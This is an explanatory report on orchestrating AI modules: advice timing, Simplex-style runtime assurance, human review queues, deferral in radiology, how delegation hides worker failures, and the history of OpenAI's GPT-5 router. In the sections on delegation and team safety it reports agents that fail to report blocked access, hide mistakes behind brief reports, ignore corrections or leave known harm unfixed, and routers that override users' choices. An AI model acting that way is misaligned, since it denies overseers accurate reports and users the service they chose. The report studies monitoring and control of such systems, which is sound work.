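In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) tested the same pattern with two Google models instead of Anthropic's tool. Gemini 3 Flash did the work at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro advised it at high effort up to four times per task. The researchers varied only how the system decided when to ask for advice.

Their own method, ARIA, uses practice tasks to learn when to seek advice. It sorts each decision point into one of 24 situations, based on the stage of the work, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the executor has already received advice. For each situation, it learns whether consulting improves the final success rate enough to justify a fixed penalty per consultation. It ignores the executor's stated confidence.

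The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| When the executor receives advice | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Customer service (τ²-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| At random moments | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
| When the orchestrator asks | 29.3 | 30.0 | 87.5 |
| At moments based on Anthropic's guidance | 41.3 | 34.7 | 83.3 |
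| When ARIA decides | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |
| The advisor does the whole task | 62.0 | 51.3 | 98.3 |

On software repair, the orchestrator asked for advice only 0.41 times per task, mostly in the final third of the work. Random timing used 2.53 consultations and ARIA 2.78, so ARIA's 20-point lead over random timing came mainly from choosing better moments. ARIA's lead over the timing based on Anthropic's guidance is less certain, because it amounts to 10 of 150 runs and the two tied on command-line work.

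Advice also beat the random mix of models that had outperformed the commercial routers. On software repair, ARIA cost $22, while matching its success rate by giving a random share of whole tasks to the stronger model would have cost about $35. One likely reason is that the system could use evidence from the work, which a router doesn't have. Another is that these two models were 44 points apart, so there was far more to gain than in the router test, where the gap was 1.6 points.

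Good advice does not help if the executor ignores it. On software repair, ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's remaining failures. Human reviewers confirmed that the advice in such cases was relevant and had reached the executor. If module A keeps ignoring module B's advice to look for amendments, the layer should give the task to B. Anthropic suggests instructing the executor to consult again when its evidence contradicts the advice, which at least makes the conflict visible.

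An advisor can also be a model trained on the executor's past failures. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), this advice raised a finance agent's cost per query by 23%. The agent still cost 37% less than at its high-effort setting and scored higher.

### The Simplex architecture

Advice leaves the weaker model in control, whereas the Simplex architecture, which the engineer Lui Sha described in 2001, can switch control from one controller to another. An advanced controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system, and a switch hands control to a simple, verified one before the system becomes unsafe. Crenshaw (2008) says this combines the safety of the simple controller with the features of the advanced one.

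Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates fallback with two sorting programs, a verified slow one and an unverified fast one. A verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the final output is correct whatever the fast program does.

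A flight controller is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. The switch instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft after the command. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

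The switch therefore has to act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no controller can save it. A car at speed v with maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If up to t seconds can pass between reaching the margin and the brakes taking effect, the switch must act when the distance to the wall falls to

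d = v²/(2a) + vt

Suppose the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of one second. At 20 metres per second, it travels 20 metres during the delay and 25 metres while braking, so it needs a margin of 45 metres. At 40 metres per second, it travels 40 metres during the delay and 100 metres while braking, so it needs 140 metres. A monitor with a fixed margin of 45 metres would be enough at the lower speed, but at the higher speed the car would be only five metres from the wall when the brakes took effect.

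A wider margin is safer but interrupts the advanced controller more often. Hobbs and colleagues describe Auto GCAS, a system that takes over a fighter jet when the jet is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, it saved a student F-16 pilot who had passed out in a turn, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. To set the margin, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would not find a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

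The company's layer also has to escalate early enough for the right person to respond. To leave on December 31 with 60 days' notice, the company must give notice by November 1. If the lawyer can take a week to respond, the layer has to escalate by October 25.

### Finding a safe controller for a language model

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the safe controller does not have to do everything the advanced one does. For the company, it could be a short program that sends nothing, saves the draft and alerts the lawyer. Engineers can verify this program, although it can't answer contract questions.

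Stopping is not always safe, though. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it fly in a safe circle as its backup. If module A has cancelled the old cleaners and not yet booked the new ones, stopping leaves the office with neither. If the notice deadline is tomorrow, sending nothing could commit the company to paying for longer. Designers therefore need a safe procedure for each stage of a task.

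Module B is not a safe controller in Sha's sense, even if it is more accurate than A, because nobody has verified what it will do. The same is true of Opus 5 when it takes over biology requests from Claude Fable 5.

The switch is also harder to build. A car's monitor measures speed and distance, but the company's monitor has to determine whether "we won't be needing you next year" ends a contract. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that checks agents' proposed changes to cloud systems. The gate enforces its approval procedure strictly, but its assessment of what a change means remains probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026), which applies a similar separation to industrial advice from language models, states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees of runtime assurance.

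Engineers also hope that a good gate will let them replace the model behind it without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that one widely used way of certifying gates does not meet the conditions for this. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) says it is an open question whether such safety methods transfer to language models. For now, Simplex fits best where a program can recognise the dangerous action exactly. The company could let module A draft letters but route every outgoing letter through a program that holds it for approval. The switch would then not have to detect whether a letter's wording ends a contract.

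### Reviewers as a queue

A person is the last resort in many of these designs, but people have limited time. Suppose the company's assistant receives 1,000 requests a day, the layer escalates 10% of them to the lawyer, and each takes six minutes on average to review. The 100 escalations take ten hours, but the lawyer has seven hours a day for reviews, enough for 70. The backlog grows by 30 cases a day and reaches 600 after 20 working days, which is more than eight days' work.

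Delays become serious before the lawyer runs out of time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for tasks that arrive at random and wait for one reviewing team:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s

Here s is the average review time, ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. Suppose c is 1. If the layer escalates 4.9% of requests, the lawyer is busy 70% of the time and the average wait is 14 minutes. If it escalates 6.3%, the lawyer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 54 minutes. If a few cases take far longer than the rest, so that c² is 5, the average wait at 6.3% rises to 162 minutes, even with the same average review time.

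Drafts from a module do not always reduce the lawyer's workload. If the lawyer spends six minutes checking each draft, and one in ten contains a missed error that later takes an hour to fix, each case takes 12 minutes on average. A lawyer who could answer from scratch in ten minutes would be faster without the drafts. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that busy reviewers who use their time rationally will check fewer drafts and check them less thoroughly, so the queue may stay short because the reviews have become worse.

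The cost rule must also account for delay. It gave the lawyer a fixed price of 200, but each case sent to the lawyer also delays the cases behind it. If that delay adds 100, choosing the lawyer over module B makes sense only when an error costs more than 2,900, instead of 1,900. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove for their model of such a queue that the risk needed to justify escalation should rise with the backlog and fall as the AI becomes less reliable. Beyond a certain load, no threshold can meet the safety standard without letting the queue grow forever, so the company needs more reviewers or fewer requests. Both papers are mathematical and do not measure real review teams.

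Review also has to happen while it can still change the outcome. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the time in which someone can still reverse the action. If no reviewer can respond in that time, the system must refuse the action by default. If the company can recall an email for 30 minutes and the average wait is 54 minutes, review after sending would come too late on average, so the layer has to hold the notice until the lawyer approves it.

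### Deferral to clinicians

Some radiology studies have measured the results of dividing work between a model and specialists. An early system, CoDoC (2023), uses a diagnostic model's confidence scores to decide whether to rely on the model or on a clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar idea to liver scarring. Its system chose between radiologists, who were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and a model that was better at diagnosing early scarring. This reduced the number of assessments radiologists had to make by 73.7% to 92.0% on its test sets.

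The reduction in workload can vary greatly between hospitals. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* had a model handle the prostate scans it was most certain about and left the ambiguous ones to radiologists. In the simulation, the radiologists' workload fell by 20% at one centre, 10% at another and not at all at a third. Letting the model read more scans alone also risked more biopsies. A company can't assume that a deferral rate from one office will hold in another.

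In breast screening, a system can shift work elsewhere instead of reducing it. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and an arbitration step settles disagreements. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review that combines results from several studies, compares ways of adding AI. In MASAI, a Swedish trial from 2023, AI allocated readings according to each woman's estimated risk. Radiologists made 44% fewer initial readings, with almost no change in arbitration.

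In another 2023 study, by Marinovich and colleagues, AI replaced the second reader. This halved the initial readings but raised arbitration by 305%, from about 5% of mammograms to about 20%. For every 1,000 mammograms, that meant 1,000 fewer readings and about 150 more arbitrations. Arbitration still rose by 113% with a threshold that made the AI flag fewer healthy women. The total work probably fell, but a queue could form wherever only a few senior radiologists can arbitrate. The company would have the same problem if it had module B check every answer from module A and sent each disagreement to the lawyer.

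### When reviewers follow wrong suggestions

Escalation helps only if the person can correct the module's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

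| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The AI was simulated, so these figures may not carry over to real clinics. But the danger could be greater in a coordinating layer, because it escalates the cases on which the module is most likely to be wrong. At the rates in the table, very experienced readers would get 71% of cases right if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and 64% if half were.

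*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without help. Explaining the AI's advice does not reliably prevent this and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed a language model even when it was wrong. It also describes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the AI did not prompt them. A lawyer who relies on the layer to flag every problem could likewise miss problems in the cases it does not escalate.

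People can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well on its own.

One precaution is to give the lawyer the question and documents first, and show module A's draft only after the lawyer has recorded an answer. This takes longer than approving a draft. If each review took nine minutes instead of six, the lawyer could handle 46 cases a day instead of 70, so the layer would have to escalate fewer than 5% of requests. The company can test whether the precaution is worth the time by adding a few cases with drafts it knows to be wrong and counting how many the lawyer corrects under each procedure.

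## How delegation hides failures in long tasks

When an orchestrator assigns part of a task to a worker, it usually receives the worker's report without a record of the work. Suppose it assigns a worker to find the terms for ending a cleaning contract, and the worker returns "60 days' notice, no charge." The orchestrator receives the same report whether the worker opened every file, opened only one, or got an error from the folder that holds the contract's amendment. It can't tell which happened unless the worker reports it or something else checks the worker's steps.

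Designers deliberately keep a worker's working text separate from the orchestrator's. A worker may read dozens of pages to find one figure. If all of them entered the orchestrator's working text, every later step would take more computation, and the extra material could mislead the model. Returning only the answer avoids this, but the orchestrator then can't see how the worker reached it.

### An unopened web page

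*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured how this arrangement affects accuracy. Each question asked for several separate facts, such as the publication years of five books or the growth rates of four economies. Some facts were old enough for the models to remember, and others were so recent that the models had to look them up. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the questions alone and as orchestrators. Each orchestrator's workers were copies of the same model, so weaker workers can't explain the results.

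The table shows the average percentage of facts that the models got right.

| Arrangement | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| One model without tools | 53 | 1 |
| One model with web search | 77 | 75 |
| Orchestrator that may delegate or answer from memory | 74 | 64 |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77 | 66 |

Delegation made little difference on older facts but lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points on recent ones. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5 got 89% of 2025 growth rates right alone and 35% when it had to delegate. Delegation raised the small model Qwen3-30B's accuracy on recent products by up to 25 points.

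In one run, an orchestrator told a worker to get a growth figure from the World Bank's website. The site's policy on automated visitors blocked the worker from opening the page, but the worker did not report this. The orchestrator then sent more requests, which were blocked for the same reason. A single agent would have had the error in its own working text and could have tried another source.

The same thing could happen in the company's archive. Module A gets an access error from the amendments folder, finds the main contract elsewhere, and reports that leaving is free. Module B turns this report into a clear, polite reply. The employee reads the reply without learning that A never opened the amendments folder.

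Websites refused 13% of page visits by single agents and 17% to 20% of visits under delegation. On facts where a website refused a visit, single agents still got about 73% right, compared with 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate and 52% when it could choose whether to delegate. This gap of about 20 points is roughly twice the overall gap on recent facts.

Lost error messages may not explain all of it. The refusals arose naturally, so the three arrangements may have encountered them while looking up different facts. The worker also received the error and could have looked elsewhere, but it had only two searches and three page visits per assignment. A single agent answering about four countries had eight searches and twelve visits, and could use most of them on the hardest country.

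Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix this by telling workers to report every page they could not open. On the 2025 growth rates, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 44% with required delegation and from 43% to 51% with optional delegation, but gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 73% to 64% with required delegation and from 70% to 62% with optional delegation. With only 30 questions, changes of this size could be due to chance. Even with the reports, GPT-5 did far worse than it had alone.

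Passing on the worker's full record would restore the missing information but lose the saving that motivated delegation. As a compromise, the company could have software, rather than module A, attach a list of failed file requests to each report. The list would be short and would not depend on A reporting the failures.

### When the assignment is wrong

Information can also be lost when a model delegates a task to a worker. In one case, GPT-5 was asked when *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, came out. It asked its worker for the release year of a song with the same title. The worker answered 2015, which was correct for the song but wrong for the original question. A verifier that checked the answer only against the worker's assignment would have approved it.

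In another case, GPT-5 described the 2026 novel *The Calamity Club* as a film in an assignment to a worker. The worker's search results showed evidence of the novel three times, but it guessed 1913, and the orchestrator gave that as its final answer. When GPT-5 added the type of work to an assignment about a recent book, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time, compared with 63% when it worked alone and added the type to its own searches. A single agent also has a better chance of recovering from such a mistake, because it sees the search results alongside the original question.

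Forbidding additions would also remove useful ones. In one case, naming the author helped a worker find the right book. A coordinating layer could instead send the user's own words with the assignment and have the verifier check the answer against both.

Without the worker's evidence, an orchestrator also has little basis for deciding whether to accept a report. One worker correctly dated a novel to 2016, but the orchestrator incorrectly recalled the year as 2022 and judged the answer wrong. Orchestrators rejected at most 0.3% of correct answers outright, but they asked for the same fact again after 6% to 9% of them.

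### Why retrying does not repair hidden faults

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared faults that produce an error message, which the coordinating layer can respond to, with faults that produce a normal-looking result. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through a chain of sums in which later stages used earlier results, and they wrote one of five faults into the prompts. They ran each fault 30 times, for 150 runs in all, then repeated the experiment with the same sums presented as a loan approval involving four job roles.

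The faults come from MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025) that lists 14 ways multi-agent systems fail, covering poor specification, coordination and verification. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| Fault | Sums | Loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The working text contains false information | 0% | 0% |
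| Workers' results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| A stage acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed on the plain sums, Claude did the calculation by hand. Nothing about the last three faults prompted a similar change, and it never recovered from them. Retrying used material that still contained the fault, so it reproduced the wrong result and delayed detection.

Suppose module A's notes wrongly state that the cleaners' contract has no amendments, and module B passes those notes to the contract-law model. Running that model again on the same notes will probably give the same wrong analysis. To correct it, the layer has to repeat the search that produced the false note, so it must first find out where the error entered.

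The zeros in the table partly reflect the design of the test. A wrong number early in a chain of sums always spoils the final total, whereas a later step in real work may not depend on the mistake or may expose it. The same applies to another 750-run test, in which Chen and colleagues put a fault in the first stage of chains of different lengths. Faults other than tool failures corrupted an average of 0.9 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.7 in a seven-stage chain. Repairing the chain from a trusted copy of its state seemed to contain the damage, but most of the gain came from having that copy, which a real system may lack.

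### Handing work to specialists

Delegation may still be worthwhile if the workers have skills or permissions the orchestrator lacks. Stojanovska and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, which found that the benefit of collaboration depends on the task's structure and the model's ability, and that the overhead can exceed the benefit.

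*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as orchestrators on 166 workplace tasks. The workers specialised in areas such as academic literature, financial markets and office reports. The researchers had decided in advance that 89 tasks called for delegation and 77 did not. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 93.5% of the tasks that did not call for it, while MiniMax-M3 failed to delegate on 79.7% of the tasks that did.

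Delegation raised the success rates of Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 by 10.2 points each compared with working alone. It cost $1.00 more per task for Qwen and $0.40 less for Kimi. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it cost $4.20 more per task and lowered the success rate. In almost half of the cases where the delegating system did better than the single agent, the orchestrator had done the whole task itself.

Good planning alone did not raise the success rate. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash their own plan for which workers to involve and when, it succeeded about as often as a single agent. Its successful runs needed fewer sequential steps but cost about 3.2 times as much. Across the eight models, a worker's failure that carried through to the final result caused over half of the cases in which delegation turned a success into a failure.

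A worker can also fail because the handoff left out something it needed. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent could use only its own department's systems and some shared tools, such as email. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the 300 tasks, though individual agents often did their own part correctly more than 80% of the time.

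On operational tasks with several stages, DeepSeek completed 78% of the stages but only 50% of the tasks. A failed stage also counted as a failure of every later stage. If each task had three stages, as was typical, DeepSeek passed the first two about 92% of the time on average and the last only 50% of the time. An agent at the end of a chain depends on everything that earlier agents passed on. Yu and colleagues found that some agents had to publish an article without receiving its text, or work on a file that nobody had sent. Others could not find a record they had to update and created a new one instead. A brief report that the record is now in the system would hide that mistake.

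A report can also become wrong after the orchestrator receives it. In *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026), twelve models managed the same pool of workers through 41 scenarios, and some of the files changed partway through. One manager acknowledged a correction in conversation but never changed the document it had already produced. If the amendment reaches the archive after module A's search, module B has to reopen the question, even though A's report was accurate when A wrote it.

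### Assignments that no worker could complete

Sometimes the worker does the task correctly and the coordinating layer rejects the result. Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026), in *Agent Mesh*, studied 147 incidents on a working platform whose agents write, test and repair software. In twelve of them, the platform's own rules and checks blocked correct work. Shaikh and colleagues call such an assignment "unwinnable".

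In the most expensive of the twelve incidents, the platform misdiagnosed which files contained a defect and barred the agent from reading or changing any others, including the one that actually contained it. The agent used 107 turns, and the platform accepted none of its changes. In another incident, a test required a program to record exactly one event, but the log still held events from earlier attempts, so the program could never pass even though it was correct.

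A faulty check makes the worker look incompetent to the orchestrator because it keeps rejecting the worker's submissions. Escalating to a stronger model doesn't help. In one incident, the platform tried a stronger model twice and still lost the component. A layer that records such cases as model failures will underrate both models.

Blaming the wrong agent can also damage finished work. In one case, a fault in two components led the platform to reopen five, and the agents responsible for the other three broke working code. Shaikh and colleagues then changed how the platform traces faults, which reduced the components reopened in that case from five to two.

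The platform also now tests its checks against examples of correct work, and won't start if any of the 13 checks rejects one. Another change lets an agent use a file after the platform has refused it twice, since repeated requests may mean that the diagnosis was wrong. This happened five times in one run, including for a file whose refusal had led to the loss of a component the day before. The rule suits mistaken guesses about where a defect is, but it would be a poor one for confidential files, where a refusal may be deliberate.

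These results come from a single platform whose own team diagnosed the incidents, with no comparison group. They are good evidence that unwinnable assignments occur, but weak evidence of how common they are or how much the remedies help. The company can still easily copy the precaution by running a correct answer through the same check and confirming that module A's permissions cover the folder before it concludes that A can't handle amendments.

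### Checkable assignments and limited authority

Google DeepMind's delegation framework, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, addresses several of these problems. Its main safeguard against hidden failure is "contract-first decomposition", in which an orchestrator may assign a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the orchestrator divides the task further until an available check can verify each part. "Find out whether leaving is free" is hard to verify, but a program can easily check the result of "List every file in the cleaners' folder and mark the ones you opened" by comparing the list with the folder and the access log.

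Some work can't be made checkable, however finely the orchestrator divides it. For example, deciding whether a vague clause in the amendment applies to this employee's office requires legal judgement. Each division also adds a handoff, and handoffs caused many of the failures that Yu and colleagues found.

Tomašev and colleagues did not test the rule, but the platform in *Agent Mesh* uses a similar one and refuses assignments that no program can check. Work on the platform had twice failed seven of eight tests before it required an explicit description of how services should structure their data. After that, two services met the requirement on the first attempt. This is encouraging, but it is one case without a control. Paduraru and colleagues propose contracts for individual steps as well, such as a rule that a check must come before any action with outside effects. A program would then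 identify the first step that broke a rule. They have not yet published results.

Monitoring becomes harder when workers delegate to other workers. If A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C, A may have no access to C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed report on C's work, so that A has to judge only how well B checks. A trusted third party could certify B's methods. The signature would show who made the report and that nobody had altered it since, but a signed statement that the archive holds no amendments could still be wrong if C had searched the wrong folder.

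Xiong and colleagues tested whether models acting as managers follow the framework's recommendation to grant workers only the permissions they need. They measured the share of accessible files that workers opened. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 49.2%, so even its workers had access to about twice as many files as they used.

That measure can penalise a sensible decision. If module B gives module A access to both the main contract and the amendment, and A opens only the main contract, B scores 50%. B would have scored 100% by withholding the amendment, even though A needed it. The study therefore shows that models grant more access than their workers use. It did not test whether tighter limits would have prevented harm or caused more failures.

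### Who is responsible for the result

People are less likely to act on a problem when others could deal with it, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams of AI agents, which scored 24 percentage points lower on safety than a single agent. The analysis then accounted for whether any agent in a run had tested the work, discovered harm, or tried to fix it.

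| What the comparison takes into account | Single agent's remaining lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Only the model and the arrangement | 24 |
| Also whether any agent tested the work | 18 |
| Also whether any agent discovered harm | 17 |
| Also whether any agent tried to fix it | 4 |

Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. Most of the reduction comes at the last step, so the main problem may be that teams find harm but don't try to fix it. But trying to fix a problem is closely tied to the score, since a run in which an agent repairs the harm will score as safer. The order of the steps also affects how much each one appears to explain.

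The remedies are better evidence because the researchers changed how the team worked. Putting one agent in charge of safety restored the single-agent pattern of testing and fixing, and so did group chat among the agents. A written safety document did not restore that pattern, but it modestly improved the score, probably by making each agent more cautious. Combining the document with an agent in charge of safety was the most reliable remedy.

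For the cleaners' contract, the company could make module B responsible for both the reply and the completeness of the file. B would then have to check which folders A had searched.

Tomašev and colleagues apply the same principle to chains of delegation, where an agent answers for everything it accepts, including the parts it passes on. In a long chain, each agent may carry out a reasonable-looking instruction without questioning it, and the person at the start can't realistically inspect every step. They therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for renewed authority.

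Before the company sends a termination notice, for instance, module B would have to stop and ask the lawyer. The lawyer would need the list of searched files and enough time to read it. Otherwise the lawyer would take the blame for a decision without really controlling it, a position that Tomašev and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone". Tomašev and colleagues have not tested firebreaks. The result for safety leads supports naming someone responsible inside a team, but it does not show that legal liability would make an agent more careful.

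## When the coordinating layer itself fails

A coordinating layer has its own competence, which is its probability of giving a task to a module that can do it. It also has an objective, which its designers chose. A fault in module A affects only the tasks that A receives, but a fault in the layer can affect every task in the system. A fault in the layer can also be hard to recognise, because the wrong answer comes from a module. If module A wrongly tells the employee that leaving the cleaners' contract is free, the layer may have been wrong to send A the question, even though the obvious explanation is that A is bad at contracts.

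### Four kinds of failure

The same wrong assignment can have four different causes.

| Failure | Why the question about the cleaners goes to module A | How to expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The router has stopped working, and A is the default | Watch for sudden changes in each module's share of requests |
| Outdated record | The router still uses A's pass rate from before an update that made A worse at contracts | Test A again |
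| Another objective | The router's settings put low spending above right answers | Give the router correct facts and check whether it still chooses A |
| Misunderstanding | The router classes the question as office administration | Have the lawyer label a sample of requests |

If the router is running, an engineer can find out why it chooses model A by correcting its inputs one at a time. If it stops choosing A once it has A's current pass rate, its record was outdated. If it stops once the request is labelled "contract law", it had misclassified the request. If it still chooses A after both corrections, its objective probably favours A.

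An outage is easy to notice when the whole assistant stops. Sending every request to a default module when the router fails keeps the assistant running but hides the fault. A router that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year, and if module A is the default, it would answer every legal question during those hours. The company could make module B the default instead and pay more for simple requests while the router is down.

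A misunderstanding may go undetected, because the router can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. The company could have it pass on requests it classifies as ambiguous, but a router that has learned to link cleaners with office supplies won't classify "Can we drop the cleaners?" that way. People can also craft requests that make a router choose the wrong module.

### Outdated records

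Suppose the layer's records give module A a 70% pass rate on contract questions and module B 85%. With the earlier prices and an error cost of 100, B is the better choice because its total cost per question is 25, compared with 31 for A. An update then raises A's true pass rate to 90%, which lowers its total to 11. The layer keeps choosing B and wastes 14 per question. If B's rate had instead fallen to 65%, its total would have risen to 45, and the layer would also have wasted 14 by choosing B over A.

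The company is much more likely to discover B's decline than A's improvement, because employees complain when B gives them wrong answers. A receives no contract questions, so it has no chance to show that it has become good at them. The layer can check for improvement by sending A a small random share of the contract questions where mistakes do little harm. If the share is 2% and the old records are still right, this adds an average of only 0.12 per question.

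An update can greatly change a module's error rate. In August 2026, OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model for free users, with GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports an internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts, in which responses with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna. A layer that still used the old model's error rate would escalate many questions unnecessarily.

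### An objective other than the user's

The best choice of module depends on the cost of an error, which may be much lower for the owner of the layer than for the user. Suppose the company buys its assistant from a supplier for a flat fee, and the supplier pays for the modules and the lawyer. A wrong answer about a contract costs the company 5,000 but the supplier only 50 in lost business. At the earlier prices and success rates, the company would want the lawyer to answer. The supplier's totals are 16 for module A, 17.50 for module B and 202.50 for the lawyer, so its router picks A. The router's estimates are correct, so testing them would not reveal the conflict.

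Speed and engagement can have a similar effect. An employee may be happier with an instant but wrong reply that leaving is free than with a correct reply, after two minutes, that there is an exit fee. A router that learns from ratings or repeat visits could then favour the quick answer.

### OpenAI's GPT-5 router

The best-known router in a consumer product, the one in GPT-5, had several of these problems. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. Fortune (2025) described it as a system of models with a router that switched to deeper reasoning when needed. Such reasoning takes longer and costs OpenAI more. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router based its choices on the type and complexity of a request, the tools the request needed, and explicit instructions such as "think hard". The router also learned from users' behaviour, and it sent people who had reached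 their usage limits to smaller models.

GPT-5's router malfunctioned on launch day and the model performed poorly, according to *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users*. Users' impressions of GPT-5 that day therefore partly reflected the router's failure. On August 12, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" and returned the older GPT-4o to the menu for all paying users, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that the interface also began to show which model had answered.

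After GPT-5's launch, use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Without a comparison with random escalation, these figures don't show whether the router escalated the right questions.

In September, OpenAI began testing the router for a different purpose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that ChatGPT might switch models mid-chat when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). The router chose a model for each message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Turley was responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users. Some had chosen that model and received answers from another, so the router was putting OpenAI's judgement of their interests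 above their stated choice.

At first, the router sent messages with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. On October 3, OpenAI updated the faster GPT-5 Instant and reported that it now handled these messages just as well. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* state that when a user had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model, the router would send these messages to GPT-5 Instant instead, so that help came sooner. OpenAI was right to revise the routing rule after updating the model and comparing it with the alternative.

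On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Its release notes say the change was made "to maximize choice", and The Decoder reports that OpenAI told WIRED these users preferred standard chat. WIRED's report, reposted as *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT's Model Router System for Most Users* (2025), adds that reasoning models cost more to run and can take minutes to answer. One unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* emphasizes cost. These explanations could all be true, since reasoning models can raise costs and also lose users by answering slowly.

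The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in August 2025 that the router was preparing the way for OpenAI to make money from free users. OpenAI withdrew the router from those users four months later, which is some evidence against that theory. In April 2026, OpenAI extended advertising to three more countries on its Free and Go plans, which did not switch to reasoning automatically.

Paying users kept the router longer, though they could not always tell when it had acted. During the GPT-5.5 period, OpenAI warned that brief reasoning might not appear on screen when Instant passed a request to the Thinking model. By late 2026, most plans no longer included automatic switching to more reasoning.

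| ChatGPT plan | Automatic switching to more reasoning | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Ended in December 2025 | A "Think" button |
| Plus and Pro | Ended in September 2026 | A slider for the amount of reasoning |
| Business | Still available | A setting to control it |
| Enterprise and Edu | Ended, except in workspaces set up for medical routing | A menu of reasoning levels |

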